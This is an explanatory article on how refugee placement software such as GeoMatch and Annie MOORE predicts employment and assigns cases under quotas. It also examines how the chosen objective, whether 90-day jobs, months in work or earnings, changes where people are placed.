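# Choosing the objective for algorithms that place refugees

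## How refugees are assigned to places

Placement determines which region, canton or town a refugee first lives in. Governments and resettlement charities have long made these decisions by hand, using quotas, family ties and staff judgement. Since 2018, several of them have also used or tested software that predicts how a refugee would fare in each available place and then recommends one. Most of this software is designed to find the set of placements that should put the most refugees in work.

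Refugees tend to stay where they are first placed, partly because the law can limit later moves, which researchers call secondary migration. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, cite a large body of research in which the first placement had large and lasting effects on refugees' employment and earnings. Switzerland restricts moves between its 26 cantons (the Swiss equivalent of states), and only 5.4% of the comparison group in that trial left their first canton within three years.

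### Resettlement and dispersal

Refugees come to be assigned a place by two routes. One is resettlement, in which a refugee who has fled to one country waits there while the government of another screens them, agrees to take them and arranges the journey. Governments reserve resettlement mainly for the most vulnerable, such as survivors of violence, children at risk and people with urgent medical needs. Far more people need resettlement than receive it. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the number in need at over 1.4 million and the number resettled in 2019 at around 63,000. By 2025 the UN refugee agency's estimate of the need had reached 2.9 million, according to Refugee Council USA's *An Overview of Refugee Resettlement in the United States* (2026).

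Asylum seekers travel to a country independently and ask for protection there. The government does not select them in advance, and its main concern is usually how to divide them among regions that must all find housing and money for them. Distributing them by formula is called dispersal. *Ethnic diversity fosters the social integration of refugee students* describes how Germany, for example, allocates asylum seekers to its federal states by quotas that reflect each state's tax revenue, population and accommodation.

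In both systems officers place a case, meaning the person or family who will live together as one unit.

### Who decides, and what they know

Until January 2025, resettlement agencies decided where to place refugees in the United States. These were about ten national charities, each with a network of local offices and partners (affiliates). Government screening came first and could take 18 months or more. Agency staff met every week or two to divide up the cases the government had cleared, and each agency then chose an affiliate for each of its cases. The agencies had no say over whom the government cleared or when those people would arrive.

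Most cases went to live near relatives or other connections in the country, so placing them took little judgement. The remaining cases, called free cases, have no family tie, medical need or legal rule that fixes their destination. In INFORMS's *Refugee Resettlement via Analytics* (2019), Andrew Trapp, who helped develop the placement tool Annie MOORE, said free cases made up around a third of the total.

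To place a free case, staff considered the family's language, nationality, composition and medical needs, along with what they knew about each affiliate. Some affiliates had no interpreter for a given language, and others could not support single parents. Staff also considered housing, English classes, job prospects and each affiliate's yearly capacity. Capacity counted people, not cases, so a family of seven used seven slots. It applied to the year in which people arrived, which was often months after placement, so staff had to fill slots using estimated arrival dates.

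Agencies did not routinely ask families where they wanted to live, according to Trapp. Staff also had little research to guide them. Stanford HAI's *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023) reports that officers relied mostly on experience and intuition for questions such as whether a family would do better in a city or a rural area. OECD's *Annie™ MOORE (Matching for Outcome Optimization and Refugee Empowerment)*, a profile in the developers' own words, estimates that the manual system sent around 20% of families to communities that could not provide proper support. The developers had a product to promote, but the figure is believable for a task that involves dozens of affiliates and a long list of requirements.

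Switzerland leaves less to judgement. Under Article 27 of the *Asylum Act of 26 June 1998*, the cantons agree on how to distribute asylum seekers, and the State Secretariat for Migration (SEM), the federal asylum authority, allocates each person to a canton. SEM must consider the legitimate interests of both the cantons and the asylum seekers. Asylum seekers can contest their allocation only on the ground that it violates family unity.

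Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration (SEM) assigns people to cantons in proportion to each canton's population, under a key cited in its *Cantonal allocations of persons with protection status S since 12th March 2022* (2025). It then balances several nationality groups separately, so that each canton also receives its proportional share of each group. Both rules are quotas, meaning limits on how many people, or people of one origin, a place receives. SEM also considers relatives already in Switzerland and people who need especially intensive care, according to *Art. 27 Abs. 1–3 AsylG* in the legal database Omnilex.

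The officers who apply these rules do not meet the applicants. They work from a central register that records age, gender, marital status, nationality and native language but, Bansak and colleagues report, not education, occupational skills, work history or command of the local language. An officer could hardly predict from this whether someone would do better in Geneva or St Gallen, and the regular procedure does not require them to. Applicants' own wishes count only in narrow exceptions, such as close family ties or health needs.

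Even this routine distribution runs on an algorithm. Herrmann, Zogg and Lutz (2024) examined it for the Swiss parliament's audit office in *Analyse des Algorithmus und seiner Nutzung zur Verteilung der Asylsuchenden*. The audit office found SEM's practices generally adequate, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2025). The newer tools also predict how each person will do.

### Why free cases make places comparable

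A tool that recommends places needs evidence of how each place affects the people who live there, and raw employment rates are poor evidence. Suppose 40% of the refugees in one city have jobs and 25% in another. If they chose where to live, the gap may exist only because people with good language skills or a job offer moved to the first city, and sending someone else there might not help them.

Free cases largely avoid this problem. When an official who has never met a family sends it to a canton because the canton has an open slot, the family's ambitions and talents play no part in the choice. Researchers can compare thousands of people of similar age, sex and origin who were placed this way in different cantons, and attribute much of the remaining gap in employment to the place itself. These placements are a natural experiment because they are roughly random, though nobody designed them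 to be.

Comparing refugees assigned to different places shows the effects of those places only under two conditions, which *The impact of co-national networks on asylum seekers' employment* sets out for Germany between 2010 and 2016. Officials must not assign people based on traits missing from researchers' data, and people must not later move in ways that depend on such traits. The paper argues that both conditions largely held in Germany. The second is less secure in Sweden. Under the "Whole-Sweden" policy, officials distributed asylum seekers at random across almost all municipalities, but the refugees could then move, and *Selectivity and Internal Migration* found that the highly skilled tended to leave for labour markets with broader opportunities. Comparing Swedish towns by the refugees living there a few years later would therefore measure the effects of those moves as well as the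 effects of the towns.

American placements are less arbitrary than Swiss ones because staff considered how well each family would fit a place. Researchers can adjust for the factors staff recorded, but neither they nor any model trained on those placements can adjust for unrecorded hunches.

Quotas also determine what information is useful. If every canton must take its share, sending one more family to a canton with plenty of jobs keeps another family out. Knowing which families would gain most from that canton therefore helps refugees overall, while knowing only that it has plenty of jobs does not. For example, a French speaker may gain more from being in Geneva than an Arabic speaker would. If so, moving the French speaker to Geneva and the Arabic speaker from Geneva to the French speaker's canton would put more people in work without changing the number in either canton.

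### The tools

Two groups of researchers used records like these to build working tools. The American resettlement agency HIAS developed Annie MOORE with academics at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Oxford and Lund. The Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford and ETH Zurich developed GeoMatch. Both tools use outcome-based matching, which means they recommend the placements that a model predicts will have the best result, in this case employment, within the quotas and other rules. Officers can overrule the recommendations. Two German projects, Match'In and Re:Match, lean towards preference-based matching, which places people according to the locations or local features they say they want.

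| Tool | Country | Operator | Start | What it maximizes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMatch | Switzerland | SEM | January 2020 | Share of months in work over the first three years | Trial placements ran to June 2023; results out in 2026 |
| GeoMatch | United States | Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service (now Global Refuge) | 2023 | Employment (at 90 days in the developers' US research) | Current use unconfirmed; few arrivals |
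| GeoMatch | Netherlands | Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers | Work under way by 2023 | Employment | Piloted |
| GeoMatch | Canada | Immigration Policy Lab with Canadian partners | Test under way by 2023 | Economic success, with location preferences | Piloted, for economic immigrants and not refugees |
| Annie MOORE | United States | HIAS | May 2018 | Number of refugees in work at 90 days | Current use unconfirmed; few arrivals |
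| Match'In | Germany | Universities of Hildesheim and Erlangen-Nuremberg, with several federal states | Early 2020s | Fit between refugees' needs and wishes and a town's features | Pilot project |
| Re:Match | Germany | Berlin Governance Platform and Pairity | Early 2020s | Fit between refugees' preferences and towns | Pilot project |

Sources differ on Annie's start date. Ahani and colleagues give 2017, while HIAS's own account, Samber's *New Software Does the Hard Work in Placing Refugees*, dates the first version's launch to May 2018. The earlier year is probably when the collaboration began. *GeoMatch*, an undated project profile from the Global Compact on Refugees, reports that staff at the Lutheran agency had used GeoMatch for more than 1,600 newly arrived refugees.

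The American entries look bleak because the system those tools served has largely stopped. The United States admitted about 100,000 refugees in fiscal 2024. President Trump suspended refugee admissions in January 2025, with case-by-case exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Refugee Admissions Program in FY2025 and FY2026* (2026) reports 7,730 admissions in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, all but three of them South African. Refugee Council USA (2026), in a statement condemning the decision, reported that the ceiling for fiscal 2027, which began in October, is 17,500, primarily for Afrikaners, and that the suspension remains in place.

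Control over placement has also moved from the State Department to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the health department, which now runs the initial resettlement programme. The office distributes cases among providers under placement plans that it approves, giving priority to reuniting people with their US ties and considering local services and capacity. In its *Placement and Coordination (PC) Program* (2026), a call for about ten new providers to start on 1 December 2026, the office asks them to consider housing, health care and local labour shortages, and to match individual cases with suitable locations. Annie and GeoMatch do a very similar job. Early employment remains a stated aim of the programme, whose services last between 30 and 90 days, as Switchboard's *Understanding the Program of Initial Resettlement* (2026) explains to caseworkers.

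The older infrastructure is fragile, and many agencies have closed or cut their staff. Seven agencies share a computer system for case placement and reporting. In February 2026, after warnings of nationwide disruption, the government announced that it would pay up to about $2 million to keep the system running (Federal Register, *Announcement of the Intent To Award an Unsolicited Cooperative Agreement*, 2026). HIAS (2026) was still offering a remote version of the initial resettlement programme that month, but it is unclear whether its staff still use Annie.

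Even if they do, the software learned from past refugees of many nationalities, hardly any of them South African, and now nearly every newcomer is South African. This work has been interrupted before. The GeoMatch team's projects with American agencies paused in 2020, when arrivals nearly stopped because of the pandemic and cuts to admissions, and resumed in 2022. A later administration could revive the projects again. For now, the strongest evidence on how such a tool performs in use comes from Switzerland.

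### Objective and proxy

An objective is the quantity an algorithm is designed to maximize. A proxy is a measurable outcome used in place of something that matters more but is hard to measure.

Someone looking for dinner in an unfamiliar town might sort restaurants on a phone by star rating and go to the top one. The diner wants a good evening, and the rating, which is the objective of the sort, is a proxy for that. This usually works well enough. But sometimes the top result is a sandwich counter that closes at three in the afternoon, so the diner can't get dinner there even though the app sorted the restaurants correctly.

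A placement is good if the family comes to have a good life there, which includes health, safety, friends, the children's schooling and whether the family would have chosen the place itself. The authorities' records mostly cover work. Samber reports that 159 of the 496 employable refugees HIAS resettled in 2017 found some form of employment within 90 days. That count doesn't show whether the jobs lasted, or whether the other 337 were idle, studying or looking after small children.

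An officer placing families by hand can consider all these aims without ranking them, but software needs a single quantity to maximize or an explicit formula for combining several. Officers can overrule the software's recommendation, but in the Swiss trial they followed it 97% of the time, so whoever picks the quantity has a good deal of influence over where people live.

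## How predictions become placements

A placement tool uses the quantity it maximizes in two steps. First, a statistical model trained on data about past refugees predicts that quantity for each new arrival in each available place. An optimizer then searches for the set of placements with the highest predicted total within the quotas. Operations researchers call this sequence predict-then-optimize.

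GeoMatch and Annie MOORE both work this way. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues brought the approach to refugee placement in 2018, testing it on American and Swiss records in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues (2018) described the design of Annie MOORE in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*.

### Predicting a person's chance of work

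The predictions are based on a table with one row per past refugee. Each row lists what officials knew before placement (age, sex, country of origin and so on), where they placed the person, and whether the person later had a job. For the 2018 test, Bansak and colleagues had data on 33,782 working-age refugees whom one large American agency resettled between 2011 and 2016, and 22,159 who arrived in Switzerland between 1999 and 2013.

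A table of past placements records each refugee's result only for the city where the agency sent them. A refugee sent to Denver has no result for Atlanta, so the model estimates one from the results of similar people sent to Atlanta. This estimate is reasonable only if officials placed people without regard to traits missing from the table.

The 2018 design fits a separate model for each place, using only data on the people sent there. The software runs a new arrival's details through every model to predict her chance of finding work in each place. Separate models let the same trait count for more in one place than in another. In the Swiss data, for example, speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones. When quotas are fixed, the optimizer can improve placements only by using differences of this kind.

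The Swiss tool used 26 models, one per canton. Each model combined many small decision trees, which sort people through a short series of yes-or-no splits on their traits. The trees were boosted, meaning that each new tree was fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Bansak and colleagues report that the inputs in the trial were the five personal details that officers see in the central register, along with case size and the year and month of arrival. The team retrained the models about every three months as new employment records came in.

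Fitting a separate model for each place can leave little data for each model. Several small cantons received less than 1% of the trial's placements, so their models had few people to learn from. The problem was worse for HIAS, which had 2,486 refugees to train on across 20 affiliates. Trapp and colleagues modelled the seven affiliates that had received at least 200 refugees separately and pooled the other 13. The pooled model gives any given refugee the same chance of work at all 13, so the optimizer can choose among them only by their capacity and services.

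The HIAS sample was small partly because Trapp and colleagues chose to train only on free cases. Refugees with relatives nearby often find work through them, and a model trained on those refugees could wrongly attribute the relatives' help to the town. The American test of 2018 trained on everyone but reassigned only free cases, 919 refugees in all. Neither choice is clearly right, because training on everyone risks bias and training only on free cases makes the estimates much noisier.

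With so little data, a simpler model may do as well as boosted trees. Trapp and colleagues tried a logistic regression with a weight for each trait and an extra weight for each combination of trait and affiliate. They added a LASSO penalty, which shrinks weights towards zero unless the data support them strongly. They tested both models on refugees who arrived in 2017, of whom 159 found work within 90 days. The predicted chances added up to 158 under the regression and 143 under the boosted trees. The two models separated refugees who found work from those who did not about equally well, and the team chose the regression.

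Getting the total right is a fairly weak test of a model. Placement depends on predicting which refugees would do better in which towns, and a model could predict 158 jobs and still be wrong about that. No held-out sample can check those predictions directly, because each person in the sample also lived in only one place.

Officers keep families together, so the software must combine its predictions for individuals into one score for each family at each location. The 2018 design used the chance that at least one member finds work, Annie adds up the members' chances, and the Swiss tool averages the chances of the adults. The choice of method affects which families get the most sought-after places.

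### The assignment as an integer program

The scores form a grid with a row for each case and a column for each place. The task is to pick one cell in every row so that the total score is as high as possible, without exceeding any place's capacity. HIAS had 329 cases and 20 affiliates in the 2017 data, so there were 20 to the power of 329 possible assignments before any restrictions. An officer can't compare them all, but a solver can find the best one if the problem is written as an integer program, an optimization problem whose decisions must be whole numbers.

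Let i stand for a case and j for a place. The program then needs five quantities:

- uᵢⱼ is the score of case i in place j, such as the expected number of family members in work at 90 days.
- sᵢ is the number of people in case i.
- cⱼ is the number of people that place j can still take.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if place j can serve case i, and 0 if it can't, perhaps because it has no interpreter for the family's language.
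- xᵢⱼ is the decision: 1 if case i goes to place j, and 0 otherwise.

The sign Σ means "add up", so Σⱼ means "add up over all places". The formulation below follows Ahani and colleagues, except for the compatibility rule, which follows Trapp and colleagues.

| The program | In words |
|---|---|
| maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ | Make the total score of the chosen placements as high as possible |
| Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every i | Send each case to exactly one place |
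| Σᵢ sᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ cⱼ for every j | Send no place more people than it can take |
| xᵢⱼ ≤ aᵢⱼ for every i and j | Send no case to a place that can't serve it |
| xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1 for every i and j | Never split a case |

One of the places is a dummy with a score of zero and unlimited capacity. The algorithm assigns a case there if it fits nowhere else, and staff then place it by hand.

The 2018 design is a special version of the problem in which every case takes up one slot, whatever its size. This makes the problem easy, because a solver can drop the last line, allow fractions, and still find a best solution made up of whole numbers. Bansak and colleagues used a solver built to find the lowest-cost way to ship goods through a network.

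Annie counts people, and it can also count school seats, English-class places and housing, each with its own maximum and sometimes a minimum. Families of different sizes then have to fit within the same limits, and no known method is guaranteed to solve every large problem of this type quickly. This hardly mattered at HIAS's scale, where an ordinary laptop handled a full year of cases in under 30 seconds.

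In 2017, HIAS staff broke 38 compatibility requirements, 26 of them about language, in roughly 12% of cases. When Trapp and colleagues turned the compatibility rule off and used the optimizer to place the same people, it broke requirements for about a quarter of them. Staff cared about interpreters and had kept most families near one without a formal rule, but the optimizer did not factor in interpreters once the rule was off. Turning the rule back on reduced predicted employment only slightly. Anything that matters about a placement has to be in the scores or the constraints, or an officer has to notice that it is missing.

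### Two refugees and two towns

The scores uᵢⱼ are also the only part of the program that depends on the objective. A small example with invented numbers shows how much the placements can depend on these scores. Two refugees need placing, and towns A and B have one slot each. The table gives each refugee's predicted chance of having a job.

| | Town A at 90 days | Town B at 90 days | Town A at three years | Town B at three years |
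|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Refugee 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Only two assignments are possible. If the objective is employment at 90 days, sending refugee 1 to A and refugee 2 to B gives 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 expected jobs. The reverse gives 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the program sends refugee 1 to B and refugee 2 to A.

If the objective is employment at three years, sending refugee 1 to A and refugee 2 to B gives 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25. The reverse gives 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10, so the program sends refugee 1 to A.

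Both refugees would do better in A on either measure, so the placement depends on who would lose more by going to B. Refugee 2 would lose more at 90 days (0.25 against 0.10), but refugee 1 would lose more at three years (0.30 against 0.15). Refugee 1 might be a nurse who needs two years to requalify, and A might be the town with the hospital.

The two versions have the same people, towns, capacities and solver, and differ only in the objective. Even if all the predictions were perfectly accurate, a tool that maximizes 90-day employment would lower refugee 1's chance of having a job three years later from 0.80 to 0.50.

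### The cost of taking the best open place

The program described so far has everyone's details at once. In practice, American agencies placed cases in weekly batches, and Swiss officers place them one at a time. Each decision is final, and nobody knows who will come next. This is called online assignment, and the obvious method is greedy assignment, which sends each case to the open place where its score is highest.

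Suppose refugee 1 arrives in October, refugee 2 arrives in March, and the objective is employment at 90 days. The greedy rule gives refugee 1 the slot in A, where their chance of work is 0.50. By March only B is left, and refugee 2's chance there is 0.20. The two chances add up to 0.70, but the best assignment would have given 0.85. If refugee 2 had come first, the greedy rule would have found that assignment by luck.

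The first version of Annie used a greedy rule, which found the best assignment for each week's batch without accounting for later weeks. Ahani and colleagues found that a large share of HIAS's cases had their highest score at the same affiliate, although some gained far more than others from going there. A greedy rule fills that affiliate early, partly with people who would have done nearly as well elsewhere.

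In a replay of HIAS arrivals from fiscal years 2014 to 2019, the greedy rule reached 89% to 92% of the hindsight optimum in five of the six years. The hindsight optimum is the highest total score an optimizer could have reached if it had known the whole year's arrivals in advance. The shortfall works out at 50 to 100 fewer refugees in work each year.

The loss fell on people who arrived late. The first quarter of refugees to arrive did better under the greedy rule than under any other. But by the time half of the year's refugees had a place, few of the most valuable slots were left. Weighting each slot by its worth to the year's total, 22% of capacity remained in 2016 and 17% in 2019. A family's prospects depended heavily on whether the government cleared it in November or June.

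By contrast, arrivals in the sixth year, 2018, came to only 48% of capacity, so the popular affiliates never filled up and the greedy rule reached 99%.

### Charging each case for its slot

The remedy is to count what a slot would be worth to someone who comes later. Ahani and colleagues do this with two-stage stochastic programming. When case i arrives, their rule picks the place j that maximizes

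uᵢⱼ + E[OPT(later cases, capacity left after placing i in j)]

The first term is the case's own score. OPT is the highest total score the integer program could reach for later cases with the remaining slots, and E means the average over the ways the rest of the year might go. Putting a family in a popular town raises the first term and lowers the second.

Put more simply, the rule takes the case's score in each place, subtracts the expected loss to later cases from using up slots there, and chooses the place with the highest result. In the 90-day example, with refugee 2 sure to come next, the loss from using the slot in A is 0.25, because refugee 2's chance of work would drop from 0.45 to 0.20 without it. The loss from using a slot in B is zero, because refugee 2 would not use it if A were free. Refugee 1's adjusted scores are therefore 0.25 in A and 0.40 in B, so the rule chooses B.

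Future arrivals are uncertain, so the software simulates the rest of the year with cases drawn at random from the past six months. It finds the best assignment for these cases and calculates, for each place, how much the total would fall with one fewer slot there, which economists call the slot's shadow price. The software repeats this several times and averages the prices. It then subtracts a place's average price, multiplied by the number of family members, from the value of placing a family there.

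Shadow prices save a lot of computation because solving one simulated year gives the price for every place at once. Calculating each value separately would take about 150 solutions for a typical weekly batch. The prices are exact only when every case is a single person, but treating families as indivisible made almost no difference to the results. Using nine simulated years instead of one improved the outcome by less than half a percentage point.

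On the same six years of HIAS data, this rule reached 98% to 99% of the hindsight optimum. HIAS adopted it as Annie 2.0.

### Choosing by simulated vote

The Swiss tool instead uses the minimum-discord rule, which Bansak and Paulson (2022) describe and test in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*. This rule also simulates arrivals for the rest of the year, ten times in their tests. Each time, it solves the full assignment problem for the new case and the simulated ones together, and records where the new case is placed. The case then goes to the location that came up most often. An official can explain this in a sentence, which is useful when a government has to defend the decision.

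Voting ignores the size of the gains in each simulation. Suppose again that refugee 1 would gain 0.10 by going to A instead of B. In six of ten simulated futures, the next person would gain only 0.05 from A, so the best assignment gives A to refugee 1. In the other four, the next person would gain 0.25, so refugee 1 should go to B. The vote is six to four for A. But the slot in A is worth 0.13 on average to the next person, more than the 0.10 it is worth to refugee 1, so the stochastic programming rule would choose B. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge this limitation. When they ran both rules on the same data, the results were very similar, so such conflicts must be rare or make little difference.

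The data covered 1,175 free cases that a large American agency placed across about 40 locations in 2016, and the simulations drew on the 2015 arrivals. The minimum-discord rule reached 95% of the hindsight optimum and the greedy rule 81%. The agency's actual placements reached 69%, just above the 67% for random placement. That comparison is a little unfair to the staff, who were mainly trying to keep within capacity and had no employment predictions.

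The 95% and the 98% to 99% from HIAS come from different kinds of tests, so they don't show that stochastic programming is the better rule. The HIAS test included refugees with family ties, whom every rule sends to the same place, and in most years it left some capacity unused. Bansak and Paulson included only free cases and set the quotas equal to the number of arrivals, so every slot had to be filled. Both differences probably made the HIAS problem easier, which would also explain why the greedy rule did better there.

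All these percentages are calculated as if the predicted scores were correct. They measure how well a rule handles the order of arrivals, and would look just as good if the predictions were worthless. Backtests and the Swiss trial address whether the placements lead to more actual jobs.

### When the forecast of arrivals is wrong

Both rules rely on simulated arrivals that resemble the real ones. Bansak and Paulson checked how much this matters by shuffling the order of the 2016 arrivals, so that no part of the year differed systematically from any other. The minimum-discord rule then reached 99.5% of the optimum, so most of the 5% it had lost came from changes during the year in who was arriving. Such changes happen when a war or a policy change brings many people of one origin within a few weeks.

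Refugees with family ties can also upset the plan, because those ties determine where they go and they take up slots there. At one affiliate of a large American agency, the share of all arrivals with ties there rose by 55% between 2014 and 2015. Software that based its simulations on 2014 would have given away slots those people needed. *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (Bansak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a method that does not use past years to anticipate arrivals. The method sets a penalty for using each affiliate's slots and adjusts it through the year as cases arrive. It also penalizes exceeding a quota and letting cases pile up at one office. On the agency's data, it did better than a version of the minimum-discord rule adapted to handle family ties, though this test was also a simulation.

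The number of arrivals can be as hard to forecast as their characteristics. Annie 2.0 uses an estimate of how many people are still to come to decide how many slots to save. HIAS normally sets capacities at 110% of the number the government announces, so Ahani and colleagues assumed that arrivals would fill 91% of capacity. In fiscal 2017 they filled 65%, and in 2018 only 46%, after the new Trump administration cut admissions and halted arrivals from six mostly Muslim countries. Under that assumption, Annie 2.0 would have saved good slots for people who never came. In 2017 it would still have reached 95% of the optimum, or 97% if staff had entered the government's revised figures when they came out in March.

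Unexpectedly high arrivals do more harm. Once the expected number has come, the best places are full and the forecast includes no later cases, so the rule becomes greedy. Ahani and colleagues built uncertainty about the total into the simulations, but this helped only slightly. They concluded that HIAS staff should be able to overrule the forecast. Staff had foreseen the 2017 cuts right after the November 2016 election, four months before the official capacities changed. The software could not have predicted those cuts from fifteen years of arrival data.

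### What the officer sees

The software's interface determines how much an officer can do with a recommendation. In Annie, each case appears as a tile under its recommended affiliate. Staff can drag the tile to another affiliate, lock it in place, and have the software reassign the remaining cases. A tile turns red if the new affiliate lacks something the family needs.

The original version also showed the predicted employment for each move. Once the software began saving slots for later arrivals, that number became misleading because it would have tempted staff to put everyone in the most popular town. Annie 2.0 therefore colours each tile by its adjusted score. A tile is green if the family's expected employment exceeds the employment that later arrivals would be expected to lose if the family took the slot, and red if it falls short.

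Swiss officers in the trial saw only one recommended canton for each case. A HIAS officer who wants to move a family closer to a particular clinic can see roughly how much the move would reduce the expected number of jobs. Being near the clinic has no score, so the screen shows only that reduction.

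## Which outcome the tools maximize, and who chose it

The American tools maximize employment about 90 days after arrival. The Swiss tool maximizes the share of months refugees work over three years. A related Canadian project for economic immigrants maximizes earnings. All three measures are about paid work, but they can rank the same people in different orders. In each country, the choice depended heavily on what the government already recorded.

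### How the United States came to count jobs at 90 days

The 90 days began as a funding period. In the early 1980s the State Department paid charities a fixed sum per refugee to cover food, clothing, shelter and help finding work during the first 90 days. Congress was worried about how the charities used this money and about high unemployment among refugees, so it ordered an audit in 1982. *Refugee Program* (1986), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the files of 1,454 refugees who arrived in five metropolitan areas in April 1984. At least 94% had received the basic services, but only about 15% had jobs.

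It was hard to say whether 15% was a bad result. The State Department wanted refugees to support themselves "as soon as feasible" but had not defined what that meant or which refugees it considered employable. It also did not judge the charities by measurable results, such as employment rates. GAO recommended that it do so, and the department broadly agreed.

Thirty years later, the U.S. Department of State had both a definition and a rule in its agreement with the Catholic bishops' resettlement agency, *USCCB/MRS FY2017 Reception and Placement Project* (2016). The agreement defined an employable refugee as anyone aged 18 to 64, with exceptions for people too ill to work and for one adult per household who had to care for a baby under one or another fully dependent person. The agency had to determine whether each employable refugee had a job at the end of the 30-to-90-day reception period,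 and to justify its continued use of any site with poor employment results. These rules are the kind of standard GAO had asked for, though it is unclear whether its 1986 audit led to them.

The government assessed every agency each year on 90-day employment, and Ahani and colleagues say this is why local offices collected the figures so diligently. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019) says its researchers used the data available, which showed whether refugees had jobs after 90 days. The developers of Annie MOORE also used 90-day employment, which Trapp and colleagues call "the only existing outcome data" from past American placements. They would have liked to use longer-term employment, health, education and household earnings, but found no systematic records of any of these.

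The State Department adopted 90-day employment as a way to monitor charities, and the researchers then used the same measure. Nobody seems to have picked it as the best measure of a good placement.

Annie therefore also maximized the number the government used to grade HIAS. An agency with better data on, say, refugees' health would still have had a reason to maximize jobs at 90 days, because a drop could count against it in the annual review.

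The contracts behind the measure ended in February 2025, when the State Department cancelled its fiscal 2025 agreements with all ten agencies, according to Documented's *U.S. Dept. of State Ends Historical Agreement with Resettlement Agencies* (2025). Any revived American tool would depend on the data the health department's new programme collects.

### Why Switzerland counts months

According to Bansak and colleagues, the Swiss placement authority, SEM, chose months in work as the target, but they don't explain why. The government's general aim is clearer. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), a register entry updated in 2024, quotes the justice minister, Beat Jans, as expecting higher employment and therefore lower welfare costs.

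Maximizing months in work fits that aim well. The federal government pays the cantons about CHF 1,500 a month for each refugee without a job. For refugees aged 25 or over, the payment generally stops once they earn more than CHF 600 a month. Each additional month of work therefore tends to save federal money.

A 90-day target would have been close to useless there, because very few refugees would have had a job at 90 days and a model would have had little to learn from. Refugees in the trial's comparison group worked 7% of the months in their first year, 14% over two years and 22% over three. Those averages imply that they worked about 38% of the months in the third year, which therefore accounts for more than half of the work that SEM's target counts.

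SEM could use this target because employers report refugees' jobs to the authorities. A month counts if it falls within any reported job. The register of these jobs does not record wages, so a month of part-time dishwashing counts as much as a month of full-time engineering. It does record when jobs start and end and whether contracts are open-ended, so SEM could have set a stricter target, such as holding a job for at least six months.

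Some wage data is available too. SEM linked the register to pension contributions for 2023 and found that refugees and asylum seekers with jobs earned an average of CHF 2,932 a month before deductions. A tool could use the same link to maximize earnings if the law allowed it and SEM kept the link up to date.

The three-year window also delays feedback to the model. The full result of a placement is available only after three years, by which time the labour market may have changed, whereas American results are available within months.

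### Earnings in Canada

*Leveraging the Power of Place* (Ferwerda, Adams-Cohen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a tool for economic immigrants, whom Canada selects largely for their skills. The tool would recommend places where a model predicts a person will earn the most, taking into account where they would like to live. The researchers could use earnings because Canada links immigrants' arrival records to their tax returns.

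Earnings probably suit skilled economic immigrants better than a yes-or-no measure of employment. Most of them will find some job wherever they go, so the places differ mainly in how good the job is. Maximizing earnings is also less risky for them than for refugees, because economic immigrants choose where to live. Someone who would rather live near a sister in Halifax than earn more in Calgary can ignore the advice.

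If a tool maximizes total earnings, raising an engineer's salary by $20,000 counts for more than finding a $15,000 job for somebody who would otherwise have none. Counting jobs avoids this drawback. Earnings also need adjusting for rent, or the tool will overrate expensive cities.

### What each measure counts and misses

Three refugees with invented work histories show how far the measures can disagree.

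| Work history | Job at 90 days | Share of 36 months in work | Earnings over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee 1 works part time from month 3 onwards, for $1,200 a month | Yes | 94% | $40,800 |
| Refugee 2 studies for 18 months, then works full time for $4,000 a month | No | 50% | $72,000 |
| Refugee 3 works in months 2 to 4 for $2,000 a month, then never again | Yes | 8% | $6,000 |

On the 90-day measure, refugees 1 and 3 are equal successes and refugee 2 is a failure. Refugee 1 ranks well ahead of refugee 2 on the share of months, but behind refugee 2 on earnings.

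Refugee 2's problem is common. Under the State Department's definition, an adult who spends the first three months learning English counts as employable but jobless. In 1986, GAO listed English classes and vocational training among the temporary reasons for unemployment, but a yes-or-no record of employment leaves out the reason.

All three measures cover only work. How much this matters depends on who is being placed. The Swiss trial's cases had 1.34 members on average, and 84% of the adults were men, with an average age of 28. For a single man of that age, having a job may be a fair measure of how well he is doing. But 43% of the refugees who came to the United States in fiscal 2024 were under 18, and a measure of employment reflects their situation only through their parents' work.

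Maximizing employment can leave adults who can't work yet with poor placements. Suppose a woman with a serious kidney disease has almost no chance of a job in any town. Her score is close to zero everywhere, so the total hardly changes wherever she goes. The optimizer will put her in whatever slot the others leave, unless a rule about medical care prevents it. Yet the choice between a town with a good hospital and one without may matter more to her than any placement matters to the people competing for jobs.

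Parents of small children raise a similar difficulty. In a 2023 federal survey, 56% of refugee women outside the labour force gave child care as a reason. The State Department exempted parents only if they had a child under one, so a mother at home with a two-year-old would normally have counted as an employable refugee without a job.

### Working and still poor

Refugees who find work may still not earn a decent living. *What Drives Refugees’ High Poverty in the Early Years after U.S. Resettlement?* (Migration Policy Institute, 2026), by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, reports that 89% of working-age refugees who had arrived in the previous five years were employed in 2023. But between 2016 and 2018, two-thirds to three-quarters of recent refugees had incomes below the federal poverty line, five to six times the national rate. The share fell to 41% in 2019, still nearly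 four times the national rate.

These figures come from different years, so they don't show that most of the refugees working in 2023 were poor. The article's comparison with Americans born in the country, 60% of whom had jobs, also makes the refugees' employment look better than it should, because it covers everyone aged 16 and over, including many retirees. Still, a family could have both a job and a very low income. In 2025 the poverty line for two adults and two children was $32,649. If only one parent worked, full time and all year, that parent would have to earn about $15.70 an hour to reach it.

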